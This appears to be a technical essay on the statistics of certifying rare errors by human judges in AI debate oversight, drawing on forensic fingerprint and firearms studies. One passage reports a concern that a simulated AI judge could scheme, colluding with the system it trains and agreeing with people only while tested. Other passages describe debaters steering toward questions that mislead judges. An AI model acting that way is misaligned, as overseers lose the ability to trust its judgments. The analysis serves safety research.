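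A total sample size can be misleading when cases are clustered. A surveillance plan for a disease of deer, in *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids*, calls for up to 100 sampling units, enough to detect the disease if it is present in 3% of them, and 30 animals in each, enough to detect it if 10% are infected. The plan treats the total of 3,000 animals as enough to detect an overall rate of 0.1%, which is correct if infections are independent between animals. But if the disease were in only 1% of the units, and in 10% of the animals there, the overall rate would also be 0.1%, and the plan would miss it about 38% of the time.

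### Questions that mislead everyone

Errors can also cluster by question. An answer key for 30,000 questions is expensive, so experimenters may prefer to write 300 questions and have all 100 judges answer each one. If nobody makes a mistake, they can conclude only that at most about 1% of questions mislead everyone. The same limit applies to questions that mislead as few as 3% of judges, because at least one of the 100 judges would usually get such a question wrong. Adding more judges per question would not lower the 1% limit.

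With all judges answering all questions, errors can cluster by judge and by question at once. For *J* judges and *Q* questions, the design effect becomes

1 + (*Q* − 1) × ICC for judges + (*J* − 1) × ICC for questions.

If both ICCs are 0.01, this is 4.98, and the bound from 30,000 error-free judgments is about 0.05%. If the ICC for questions is 0.1 instead, the bound is about 0.14%. Giving each judge a separate set of 300 questions removes the last term.

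The ICC is probably higher for questions than for judges, because experimenters can screen out careless judges, while trained debaters seek out misleading questions.

### Models for clustered errors

When a test does contain errors, a statistical model can estimate how they cluster. The simplest, the *beta-binomial model*, assumes that each judge has a personal error rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and that the judge's errors are independent given that rate. The average rate is α/(α + β), and the variance of each judge's error count is the variance for independent errors multiplied by the design effect, as *Performance of several types of beta-binomial models in comparison to standard approaches* sets out for medical studies. The ICC is 1/(α + β + 1).

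The model estimates the average error rate and how much the rate varies between judges. It needs only the number of judgments and errors for each judge, but each judge must have made several judgments. Experimenters can fit the same model to questions by counting the errors on each question, but it handles only one kind of clustering at a time.

The ICC can't be estimated well from only a few errors. Suppose 100 judges make three errors in 30,000 judgments, each by a different judge. Three errors would fall on three different judges 97% of the time if all judges were equally good, and about 16% of the time if the ICC were 0.01 and the average error rate were 0.01%. The result makes an ICC of 0.01 less likely but doesn't rule it out.

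The bound also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution of error rates across judges, which an error-free test can't reveal. If 100 judges each make 300 judgments without error and the ICC is 0.01, the beta-binomial model gives a bound of about 0.02%, compared with 0.03% for a model in which a small group of judges is careless and the rest are perfect. At an ICC of 0.1, the bounds are 0.09% and 0.3%.

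A *crossed-effects model* handles judges and questions together. In the usual version, the log-odds that judge *j* gets question *i* wrong are

*a* + *u*ⱼ + *v*ᵢ,

where *a* sets the general level, *u*ⱼ is higher for worse judges and *v*ᵢ is higher for harder questions. The model assumes that *u* and *v* follow normal distributions and estimates how widely each one spreads. It needs overlapping data, in which each judge answers many questions and several judges answer each question, though not everyone has to answer everything.

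The model can distinguish a bad judge from a judge who was given hard questions. But its estimates of question difficulty depend mainly on questions that several judges get wrong, and at an error rate of 0.01%, a test of 30,000 judgments contains only about three errors. With no errors, the best-fitting *a* is minus infinity. A normal distribution describes gradual differences in difficulty, so even with plenty of errors it fits badly if 1% of questions mislead nearly every judge and the rest mislead hardly any.

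Analysts can misread the output in two ways. The first is to treat the error rate for a typical judge on a typical question as the average error rate. If *u* has a standard deviation of 1, *v* has a standard deviation of 2, and a typical judge errs on a typical question 0.01% of the time, the average error rate is about 0.11%, because hard questions and weak judges contribute most of the errors.

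The other mistake is to put the model's own ICC into the design effect. The model's ICC is on the log-odds scale, but the design effect requires an ICC on the scale of proportions. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, which analyses diabetes patients in British general practices, found much larger ICCs on the log-odds scale than on the scale of proportions. For judges with an average error rate of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 1 in their log-odds, the ICC is 0.23 on the log-odds scale and about 0.0017 on the scale of proportions.

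### How much human judges differ

An experimenter planning an error-free test has to take the ICC from another source, and few are available. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expects people to differ in how well they judge debates. It cites Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, in which some amateurs forecast world events better than their peers and kept that lead for years. This suggests such differences last, but it doesn't give an ICC for errors in debate.

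The sample size in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment on confirmation bias implies a rough figure for how much judges differ. Their simulation indicated that 106 people answering 48 questions each would give a 90% chance of detecting a four-question difference between two groups. For a simple comparison of averages, this implies that people's scores have a standard deviation of about 6.3 questions. The standard deviation would be 3.2 if everyone had the same ability and were right 69% of the time, as one group was in their preliminary experiment. The gap between these two standard deviations corresponds to an ICC of about 0.06. This figure is inferred from a planning assumption and applies to error rates around 30%, so it shouldn't be treated as an estimate for rare errors.

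The bound for rare errors depends on what we assume stays constant as the error rate falls. If the ICC stays at 0.06, the design effect for 300 judgments per judge is about 19, and 100 error-free judges give a bound of about 0.19%. Alternatively, the differences between judges might stay constant relative to the average error rate. In Recchia and colleagues' case, the standard deviation of judges' error rates would be about 37% of the average. If that ratio also held at an average rate of 0.1%, the ICC would be about 0.00014, the design effect only 1.04, and the bound about 0.01%.

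*Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* observes that ICCs are generally higher for more common outcomes. It cites Pagel and colleagues' analysis of five community trials, in which the ICC for maternal death, a rare outcome, was between 0 and 0.00051. Pagel and colleagues warned that their estimates for rare outcomes were unlikely to be reliable. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* adds that ICC estimates are often very imprecise, especially with few clusters.

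*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* therefore recommends the ICC for planning studies of yes-or-no outcomes, except when the proportion is very small. It discusses the *coefficient of variation* as an alternative, which is the standard deviation of the clusters' rates divided by their average. For rare errors, the ICC is roughly the square of this coefficient times the error rate. The coefficient is easier to think about. For example, an ICC of 0.01 at an average error rate of 0.04% means a coefficient of 5, which would be surprising among screened professionals but not if a few judges in a hundred have misunderstood the task.

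Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that judges' errors may cluster on the questions an AI system gets wrong. Participants in their main experiment became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In a reanalysis of an earlier experiment, the researchers also suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Judges who do this inherit the model's errors there. In the preliminary experiment, the model alone was right 75% of the time, so judges who always accepted its answer would all be wrong on the same 25% of questions, and the ICC for questions would be 1.

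These findings are a reason to expect shared errors when judges use the same AI tools, but they can't be used to determine the ICC for a particular test. An experimenter without data from similar judges and questions should report the bound for several ICCs, along with the cautious figures of 3% for judges and 1% for questions.

### Kinds of question that a random sample misses

Suppose questions about time zones make up 0.2% of leaf questions, and judges get half of them wrong. These questions add 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate, so it reaches a target of 0.1% even if judges make no other mistakes. A random sample of 1,000 questions contains none of them 13.5% of the time. A sample of 300 contains none 55% of the time, and having 100 judges answer each question doesn't change that. It takes 1,497 random questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

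An overall bound can still be valid here, because it allows for unlucky samples, but only until trained debaters change the mix of questions.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* asks whether people who judge well in one domain also judge well in others, and notes evidence that expertise often fails to carry over. Unless experimenters can assume that it does, they need a separate bound on the error rate for each kind of question. If every kind has an error rate of at most 0.1%, so does any mixture of them, and debaters can't push the rate above 0.1% by shifting from one kind to another.

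Separate bounds are expensive. Testing 20 kinds at a target of 0.1% takes 2,995 error-free judgments per kind if each bound has its own 95% confidence. But if the true rate were at the target for every kind, at least one of the 20 tests would wrongly pass the judges with a probability of 64%. To keep the risk of any false bound at 5%, experimenters can divide the 5% equally, which leaves each test 0.25%. The number of judgments per kind is then

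ln 0.0025 / ln 0.999, rounded up = 5,989,

or 119,780 in total. At 15 minutes each, that is nearly 17 years of full-time work, compared with 0.4 years for one overall bound.

Good judges would also rarely pass all 20 tests. If their true error rate is a tenth of the target, they have a 55% chance of making no errors in 5,989 judgments on one kind of question, but only about a six-in-a-million chance of doing so on all 20 kinds. Allowing five errors per kind raises their chance of passing every test to 91%, but it takes about 15,200 judgments per kind, or about 300,000 in total, which is 42 years of work. These figures still assume a new judge and a new question for each judgment.

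Experimenters have to list the kinds of question before the test. If they define a kind after noticing that errors cluster there, they can't use the same data to bound its error rate, and a kind that nobody thought of has no bound of its own. Even with separate bounds, debaters can choose questions within a kind. For example, if the kind is questions about software licences, they could always pick the same confusing clause.

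Some kinds of question that judges often get wrong may not need a test. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block types of claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving likewise hopes that other methods can handle errors when we know where they occur. For example, if the real system sends time zone questions to a computer program instead of a judge, experimenters can leave them out of the judges' test.

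### Panels and the errors they share

A majority vote removes random errors but not systematic ones. Condorcet's jury theorem, which *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cites when it discusses voting, assumes that people vote independently, so it doesn't cover errors they share.

Two pools of judges might each be wrong 5% of the time. In the first pool, all errors are independent. In the second, 1% of questions mislead 80% of judges, and each remaining question misleads about 4.2%. An experiment that asks one judge per question would find the same 5% error rate in both pools.

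| Judges on the panel | Error rate, independent errors | Error rate, some misleading questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.0% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 1.0% |
| 15 | 0.00002% | 1.0% |

If errors are independent, a panel of seven could meet a target of 0.1%. No panel can meet it in the other pool, because most judges still get the misleading questions wrong.

The second pool tests Buhl and colleagues' claim that random errors should "wash out over the course of training". About 84% of the pool's errors occur on ordinary questions, and voting removes almost all of them. Training has a similar effect. Judges reward the honest side about 96% of the time on an ordinary question, so the system learns to be honest there. On a misleading question, they reward the dishonest side 80% of the time, so the system learns to be dishonest, and averaging over more debates only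 reinforces this. Random errors therefore do wash out in a simple win-or-lose game, but a measured error rate of 5% doesn't show how much of the error is random.

Debaters can also increase the share of debates on misleading questions. If they steer half of all debates to these questions, a panel of five judges is wrong 47% of the time, compared with 42% for a single judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives a further reason for caution about panels of AI models, which might stand in for human judges during training. AI outputs may be more correlated than people's because the models share weights, data and training processes.

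To measure shared error, experimenters need at least two judges per question who answer without consulting each other. They then count how often both are wrong. If *b* is that share,

ICC for questions = (*b* − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

In the first pool, both judges are wrong on 0.25% of questions, and the ICC is 0. In the second, both are wrong on about 0.82%, and the ICC is 0.12. In a test of 2,000 questions, both judges would be wrong on about 5 questions in the first pool and 16 in the second, which is usually enough to tell the pools apart.

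When judges rarely err and their errors are independent, two of them will very rarely get the same question wrong. If each errs on 0.1% of questions, both will be wrong on about one question in a million, so finding even one such question among 10,000 is strong evidence of shared error. Finding none is weaker evidence against it, because the two judges could still share mistakes on up to 0.03% of questions.

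Panels can have different error rates even when pairs of their judges are wrong together equally often. If the difficulty of questions followed a beta distribution with the same 5% average and the same ICC of 0.12, a panel of five would be wrong about 1.2% of the time, close to the 1.0% in the table. A very large panel, however, would be wrong only about 0.14% of the time instead of 1.0%, because few questions would mislead a majority. Certifying a panel therefore requires testing panels of the size that the real debates will use, and each panel decision counts as one judgment, however many people voted.

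## Certifying with fewer judgments

If a test for a target error rate of 0.01% passes judges after fewer than 29,956 error-free judgments, it has a more than 5% chance of passing a judge whose error rate is exactly 0.01%. A better formula can't change this, because the chance of a perfect run depends only on the error rate and the number of judgments. To run a smaller test, experimenters need outside information about the questions, the judges or how mistakes arise, and the bound will be wrong if that information is wrong.

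### Letting software settle what it can

Software can settle some leaf questions, for instance by running the disputed function or checking a formal proof. Suppose it settles 95% of the leaf questions in real debates and is never wrong about them. Judges then decide only the other 5%, so an overall target of 0.01% allows them an error rate of 0.01%/0.05 = 0.2% on those questions. Certifying that rate takes 1,497 error-free judgments, or about 374 hours of judging instead of 7,500. The debaters still have to run about 30,000 debates to produce 1,497 questions that the software can't settle.

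Ray and Thakkar calculate the same reduction for computer programs. If a solver proves that a program is correct on all but a share *w* of its inputs, showing a failure rate of at most τ takes about 3*w*/τ failure-free runs on the remaining inputs, instead of 3/τ runs sampled from all inputs. For a target of one in a billion, proving 99.9% of the inputs correct reduces the test from three billion runs to three million. If *w* is no larger than τ, the program needs no runs.

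That result is a calculation that assumes testers know exactly how often each input occurs. Ray and Thakkar tried the method on 126 programs from a public verification benchmark. Combining proofs with sampling did better than sampling alone on 64 programs and worse on 62.

In a debate, the share of questions left to judges can change, because debaters who find people easier to fool than software will steer towards questions that software can't settle. If half of all leaf questions go to judges, an error rate of 0.2% on them produces an overall rate of 0.1%, ten times the target. Experimenters need only debates and software to measure this share, but they have to repeat the measurement whenever the debaters change.

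The software's mistakes also count toward the target error rate. If it is wrong on 0.005% of the questions it settles, the error rate allowed for the judges falls from 0.2% to about 0.105%, and the test grows to about 2,850 judgments. Even a flawless proof checker can contribute errors if someone translates the question into the wrong formal statement.

The smaller test isn't always easier to pass. Suppose judges would be wrong on 0.002% of all leaf questions, a fifth of the target. If their errors are spread evenly across the questions, they have a 97% chance of passing the test of 1,497. If all their errors fall on the 5% that software can't settle, they have a 55% chance, the same as in the full test.

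### Testing suspected hard questions more often

When software can't settle the easy questions, experimenters may still believe they know which ones are hard. With *importance sampling*, they include suspected hard questions more often than those questions occur in debates, then weight each error by the question's share of debates divided by its share of the test.

Suppose the experimenters suspect that errors are concentrated in a group that makes up 5% of leaf questions. In a test of 3,000 judgments, they take 2,700 from this group and 300 from everything else. To estimate the overall error rate, they count each error inside the group as 1/18 of an error and each error outside it as 9.5 errors. If judges never err outside the group, 2,700 error-free judgments inside it put the overall error rate below about 0.0056%. A random sample would need about 54,000 error-free judgments to establish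 the same bound.

Suppose the experimenters have overlooked one kind of hard question outside the group. Such questions make up 0.1% of all leaf questions, and judges get half of them wrong. The overall error rate is then at least 0.05%, nine times the supposed bound. Oversampling makes these errors harder to find, because the 300 judgments outside the group have an 85% chance of containing none of them, compared with 22% for 3,000 randomly chosen judgments.

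A valid bound has to allow for such errors. Without an assumption about the questions outside the group, 300 error-free judgments show only that judges err on fewer than about 1% of them. The overall bound is then about 0.94%, compared with 0.1% from a random sample of 3,000. In an error-free test, no split of the judgments between the group and the rest does better than the natural one, because the errors could all be inside the group or all outside it. The saving depends entirely on other evidence that judges rarely err outside the group.

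*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a single batch of 1,024 labelled outputs to estimate how often fine-tuned language models fail. Its estimates track direct counts down to rates of a few in 100,000, where the same number of labels on randomly sampled outputs would usually reveal no failure. But importance sampling can give estimates far below the direct count when the batch covers few of the ways a model can fail, and far above it when one rare failure appears in the batch and carries a large weight. In the debate example, a single error outside the suspected group would add 0.32 percentage points to the estimated error rate.

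Users of importance sampling usually report a single estimate or an interval that is accurate only for large samples, and neither is a certified bound. According to Ray and Thakkar, a bound that holds for a finite sample requires a limit on the weights, and therefore a minimum chance of testing every question that could occur.

Experimenters can look for overlooked kinds of question without using judges, by drawing leaf questions at random and sorting them by kind. If they can list *M* possible kinds in advance, the simplest bound in Colombi and colleagues implies, with 95% confidence, that each kind missing from a sample of *n* questions makes up at most ln(*M*/0.05)/*n* of all leaf questions. With 100 kinds and 30,000 questions, this is about 0.025%. If judges always got a kind that common wrong, it could still push the error rate above a 0.01% target on its own. Colombi and colleagues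 also prove that when the number of kinds has no limit, no useful bound chosen before seeing the data can hold in every case.

Oversampling is therefore better for finding errors than for certifying their absence. If judges fail often on the suspected questions, experimenters find out early and can avoid paying for the full test.

### Splitting a rare error into common stages

*Multilevel splitting* estimates the probability of a rare event as a product of larger probabilities. Ray and Thakkar cite a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on particle transmission as an early source. If few simulated particles get through a thick shield, a physicist can count how many get a quarter of the way, copy those, count how many copies get halfway, and so on.

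Suppose an error has a probability of 0.01% and must pass through four stages, each with a 10% chance of leading to the next. With 1,000 runs per stage, the product of the four estimated probabilities has a standard error of about 19% of its value. Reaching the same precision by counting complete errors would take about 280,000 runs instead of 4,000.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies this idea to unlikely outputs of language models, using a score to define the stages. The method works there because a computer can return to an intermediate stage and continue from it repeatedly. To use it on human judges, experimenters would need to identify stages that every wrong judgment passes through and put many judges into the state of someone at a given stage. They can't reproduce one judge's misunderstanding in another, even by giving the new judge the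 same half-finished notes.

In a simpler, two-stage version, a judge answers each question and a reviewer checks the answer. If the judge errs on 1% of questions and the reviewer misses 1% of those errors, the final error rate is 0.01%. To show that reviewers miss at most 1%, experimenters need 299 real errors by judges, all of them caught. Judges who err 1% of the time make that many errors in about 29,900 judgments, so this method takes about as many judgments as testing the final error rate directly.

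The experimenters could instead measure how often reviewers err on ordinary questions and multiply the two rates. This is valid only if the errors are independent. If reviewers miss half of the judges' errors because the same wording misleads both, the final error rate is 0.5%, 50 times the calculated 0.01%. Planting errors for reviewers to catch would take fewer judgments than waiting for real ones, but planted errors may be easier to notice.

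### Extrapolating from near misses

Another proposal is to count judgments that were nearly wrong. Let a judge's score be the probability they give to the correct answer, so that a score below 50% is an error. Suppose that in 3,000 judgments, 10% of scores are below 90%, 1% are below 80% and 0.1% are below 70%. If the share keeps falling tenfold with every ten-point drop in score, 0.001% of scores will be below 50%. Certifying that error rate directly would take about 300,000 error-free judgments.

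But suppose one question in 2,000 misleads judges into giving the correct answer a score of 5%. These questions produce no near misses. The true error rate is then about 0.05%, 50 times the extrapolated rate, and there is a 22% chance that 3,000 judgments will include no such error.

The extrapolation is valid only if rare errors are extreme cases of ordinary hesitation, and if the shares keep falling in the same way beyond the range of the data on the questions that trained debaters choose. Existing evidence doesn't support this. In the experiment on 10 scientific discoveries, a quarter of the most confident judgments were wrong, and Recchia and colleagues' participants grew more confident even in an AI system's wrong answers.

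It is hard to find a better score than stated confidence, even for machines. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates how often users get a language model to break its safety rules. It notes that there is no natural measure of closeness to such a failure, so it learns one from the internal states of a safety model. Experimenters have no comparable record of a person's thinking.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains why such a measure is hard to learn. The ideal score at any moment is the probability that the rare event will eventually happen. At the start, this probability is the unknown error rate itself, so calculating the score would mean already having solved the problem. Training a model to predict the score requires examples of the rare event, and at an error rate of 0.01%, only about one judgment in 10,000 provides one.

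### Checking the results along the way

A *sequential test*, unlike a fixed test, lets experimenters check the results after every judgment and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

In one such test, for a target of 0.1%, the experimenters compare two possible error rates, 0.1% and 0.01%. After each judgment, they calculate how many times more likely the results so far would be at the lower rate. A correct judgment raises this ratio by about 0.09%, and an error divides it by ten. The judges pass when the ratio reaches 20. If their true error rate is 0.1% or higher, the chance that they ever wrongly pass is at most 5%, however often the experimenters check the ratio.

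In the sequential test, judges who make no errors pass after 3,327 judgments, compared with 2,995 in the fixed test. No valid sequential test can pass them before 2,995. The sequential test helps judges who make one error, because they can continue and pass after 5,885 judgments in total if they make no more. If the experimenters stop at the second error, judges with an error rate of 0.01% pass about 90% of the time and need about 3,800 judgments on average. The fixed test that allows one error passes them 92% of the time and needs up to 4,742 judgments.

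The saving is much larger for bad judges. A pool with a 1% error rate makes its second error after 200 judgments on average, so the experimenters rarely need to collect thousands. Giving up early can't wrongly pass anyone, so a plain zero-failure test can also stop at the first error.

A *confidence sequence* extends this idea from a pass-or-fail decision to an upper bound on the error rate, updated after every judgment. With 95% probability, all of these bounds are above the true rate at once. Ray and Thakkar use confidence sequences because their program uses earlier results to decide where to sample next, which would invalidate an ordinary interval. They estimate that this increases the number of judgments needed by a small factor.

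The number of judgments needed depends on how well the sequence suits the expected error rate. The test above takes only 11% more judgments than the fixed test because it concentrates on a rate of 0.01%. A sequence that gives equal weight to every error rate from 0% to 100% needs about 12,400 error-free judgments to reach a bound of 0.1%, four times as many as the fixed test.

Sequential methods don't correct for clustered errors or a changing population. If the first 3,327 judgments come from 12 people, the ratio can reach 20 before the experimenters have learned much about how judges differ. They should assign judges and questions in random order and limit how many judgments each person makes before the test can stop.

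### Starting from prior evidence

Experimenters may have reasons to expect a low error rate before the test begins, such as the judges' training or their record in similar work. An *informative prior* expresses this expectation as a probability distribution. For example, a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10,000 gives a 95% upper bound of 0.03% before anyone judges a question. After 3,000 error-free judgments, the bound falls to 0.023%. The judgments alone would give 0.1%, so the final bound depends mostly on the prior.

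Few people could justify every detail of such a distribution. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a few probabilities and uses the worst distribution consistent with them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes this approach for software, where assessors want to know how confident they can be in a bound after a number of failure-free tests.

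Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 0.01%, and an assessor is 90% sure that the judges' error rate is at most 0.001% but has no further opinion about it. In the worst case, the error rate has a 90% chance of being exactly 0.001% and a 10% chance of being just above 0.01%. The odds that the judges meet the target therefore start at 9 to 1. Being 95% sure requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test only has to multiply the odds by about 2.1.

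| Prior probability that the error rate is at most 0.001% | Error-free judgments needed to be 95% sure of the target |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

Raising the prior probability from 90% to 95% removes the need for a test. At 50%, the method requires more judgments than the standard one because it has to allow for the worst case. Anyone who uses it to save judgments has to justify a prior of 90% rather than 80%, and that takes the kind of evidence about rare errors that the test was meant to provide.

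Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much the unstated parts of a prior can affect the amount of testing needed. In one example, an assessor wants to be about 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 tasks without failing. With a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 failure-free tasks. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assumes the worst within each range, it can take 46,861 tasks. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how probability is distributed within the ranges.

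One failure raises the two figures to 9,229 and 52,320. Salako and Muhammad also repeat Littlewood and Wright's warning that when developers fix a fault and restart the test, it is more cautious to keep counting the failure and assume that the fix changed nothing. The equivalent for debate would be to retrain the judges after an error but keep that error in the calculation.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests might be correlated and the prior evidence is weak, a growing run of successes can eventually lower an assessor's conservative confidence in a bound. A reliable program would produce a long run of successes, but so could strongly correlated tests. An assessor who can't rule out strong correlation needs evidence that the tests are different enough from one another.

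### Using AI to predict human errors

An AI model can examine far more judgments than experts can mark. *Prediction-powered inference* combines its predictions with a smaller set of marked judgments. The model predicts which judgments are wrong in both sets. The experimenters then calculate

estimated error rate = predicted error rate in the large set + (actual − predicted error rate in the marked set).

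The second part corrects the model's bias. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions therefore don't invalidate the result, although they don't make it more precise either. The marked judgments have to be separate from those used to train the model, or its predictions will look too accurate and the interval will be too narrow.

When the predictions are weighted optimally and the unmarked set is very large, the number of marked judgments needed falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between predicted and actual errors. The table shows this reduction for judges with an error rate of 0.1%.

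| Errors the model catches | Correct judgments it wrongly flags | Saving in marked judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | 90% |
| 90% | 1% | 7% |
| 20% | none | 20% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 3% |

In the second row, the model is right about 99% of the time, but it raises about 11 false alarms for every error it catches. The last two rows are more realistic if judges and the model misread the same questions, because the model then misses the errors that matter most. These savings apply to the precision of an estimate. If the marked set contains no errors, the experimenters have no data on how many errors the model misses, so they can't certify a lower bound without assuming a catch rate.

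Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, study certification directly. They use a small set of human labels to measure how many failures an AI grader catches and how often it raises false alarms, then test the failure rate on a large set that only the AI has graded. They also prove when this has a better chance of passing a good system than the human labels alone. For rare errors close to the target, their condition simplifies to

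false alarm rate < target × catch rate × (2 × catch rate − 1).

The grader therefore has to catch more than half of the errors. If it catches 90% and the target is 0.1%, it can wrongly flag only about 0.07% of correct judgments. Estimating the catch rate also requires real errors, and finding 100 of them at an error rate of 0.1% takes about 100,000 marked judgments. Feng and colleagues illustrate their method with a failure threshold of 25% and 100 human labels. They warn that the method's normal approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds as a possible remedy.

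Two other recent methods relax different parts of the procedure. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also models the catch and false alarm rates, and can let them vary between kinds of output. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) allows sequential testing and lets researchers improve the predictive model during the test. Neither method gives information about errors that the model misses and the marked set doesn't contain.

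Developers might go further and replace human judges with a model that simulates them, as the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues does during training. Showing that the simulation disagrees with human judges on at most 0.01% of leaf questions takes 29,956 comparisons with no disagreement, so people must still make that many judgments. If the developer splits a total error allowance of 0.01% equally between the people and the simulation, each needs a bound of 0.005%. That takes 59,914 error-free judgments for the people and 59,914 comparisons with no disagreement for the simulation.

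Random comparisons may also miss deliberate deception. Buhl and colleagues worry mainly that the simulated judge could scheme to misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system it helps to train. Such a judge could agree with people throughout the test and disagree with them later. Buhl and colleagues suggest showing that the judge is unable to deceive in this way, but they leave open whether this argument will work for sufficiently capable models.

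## What other fields have learned from measuring rare human errors

Every way of shrinking the test relies on knowing something about how people make errors, such as how much judges' error rates differ and how often judges make the same mistake. Forensic scientists have counted errors in thousands of decisions by trained examiners. In these *black-box studies*, researchers who know the true origin of each item record the examiners' answers but not their reasoning.

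An examiner who compares two fingerprints can make two kinds of error. In a *false positive*, the examiner declares a match between prints from different people. In a *false negative*, the examiner declares an exclusion when both prints come from the same finger.

### Fingerprint examiners

The first large study was *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011). The researchers gave 169 practising examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 520 matching and 224 nonmatching pairs. To make the nonmatching pairs difficult, they searched an FBI database of 58 million people for similar-looking prints.

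The examiners made six false positives in 4,083 comparisons of nonmatching pairs, or 0.15%, which the paper rounds to 0.1%. They made 450 false negatives, or 7.5% of the comparisons of matching pairs. Even if all the judgments were independent, the upper bound on the false positive rate would be 0.29%, so the study can't show that the rate is as low as 0.1%.

Examiners also correctly excluded nonmatching pairs more often than they correctly identified matching ones. Ulery and colleagues suggest this is partly because the profession treats false positives as the more serious error. If debate judges were similarly reluctant to give one of the two verdicts, a dishonest debater could frame disputes so that the honest side needs that verdict.

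The two kinds of error were also spread differently. Five examiners made all the false positives, and no two of them made the same one. But 85% of examiners made at least one false negative, and on some pairs nearly everyone did. For example, 15 of the 18 examiners who saw one distorted pair wrongly excluded it.

Examiners wrongly excluded 5.3% of the matching pairs they were shown. Ulery and colleagues estimate that two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same matching pair 0.85% of the time, compared with about 0.3% if all matching pairs were equally misleading. This implies an ICC for questions of about 0.11, close to the 0.12 in the earlier invented pool of judges, where larger panels stopped helping once the error rate reached 1%.

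The false positives may have had a shared cause too. Four of the five crime-scene prints that led to them came from galvanised metal treated with the same chemicals, compared with only 18% of the crime-scene prints in all nonmatching pairs. The researchers noticed this afterwards, so it could be chance. If it isn't, the false positive rate on this kind of print is several times the average.

In a follow-up study, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), 72 of the examiners each judged 25 of their old pairs again after about seven months. They repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive. Some of the variation in experts' answers is therefore random, even when they look at the same images.

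The FBI's database has since grown from 580 million fingers to 1.28 billion, according to the draft instructions for Noblis' *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022), so a search may now return nonmatching prints that look even more alike. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports the study's results. The study assigned each of 156 examiners 80 nonmatching and 20 matching pairs. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, count 11,394 responses to nonmatching pairs and 2,830 to matching ones.

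Examiners gave false positives in 0.2% of their responses to nonmatching pairs and false negatives in 4.2% of their responses to matching pairs. The researchers found no evidence that the larger database had increased false positives. No two examiners made the same false positive, but other examiners reproduced 15% of the false negatives.

One participant made most of the false positives. The overall rate of 0.2% corresponds to about 23 errors, so this person probably made at least 12 on about 80 nonmatching pairs, an error rate of about 15%. Without this participant, the overall rate would have been about 0.1%. But finding one such examiner among 156 means that up to 3% of all examiners could be similar, which would add about 0.45 percentage points to the average error rate. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on whether the sample happens to include such a person.

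An examiner's error rate also leaves out what happens before the comparison. In a laboratory test summarised by CSAFE (2025), a US centre for forensic statistics, examiners made no false positives and two false negatives when the database search returned the right candidate. But they reported no match for 41% of the test prints, although the source was in the database. A debate can fail in a similar way if the judge answers every leaf question correctly but the honest debater never reaches the one that matters.

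### Firearms examiners

Firearms examiners compare the marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, gave 173 volunteers a total of 4,320 bullet comparisons and as many cartridge case comparisons. They chose guns and steel ammunition that make comparisons difficult. After they removed unusable responses, the counts were:

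| Item | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Bullets | 20 of 2,842 (0.70%) | 41 of 1,405 (2.92%) |
| Cartridge cases | 26 of 2,835 (0.92%) | 25 of 1,420 (1.76%) |

Monson and colleagues reject the Clopper-Pearson interval because it assumes that all examiners have the same error rate. That interval would run from 0.43% to 1.09% for false positives on bullets, while their beta-binomial model gives 0.31% to 1.42%.

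The statistical test they used to justify this choice mostly measured how willing examiners were to give a definite answer, because errors were too rare to test on their own. But the error counts also support the choice. Ten examiners made all 20 false positives on bullets, and two of them made four each.

These counts give a rough estimate of the ICC for rare errors. For each false positive, the same examiner made on average 1.7 others in about 17 further comparisons of nonmatching bullets. That is a rate of 10%, compared with 0.7% overall, and implies an ICC for judges of about 0.09. The same calculation for the 2025 fingerprint study gives a lower bound of about 0.07.

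Both estimates depend on a handful of people, but they are a reason not to assume that the ICC is tiny when errors are rare. In the earlier example, 100 judges each made 300 judgments without error. With an ICC of 0.09, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.28%, compared with 0.01% if the judgments were independent.

### Are inconclusive answers errors?

Fingerprint and firearms examiners can also answer that the evidence is inconclusive. Firearms examiners did so for 65% of the nonmatching bullets. Most studies keep these answers in the denominator but don't count them as errors, which in effect scores them as correct.

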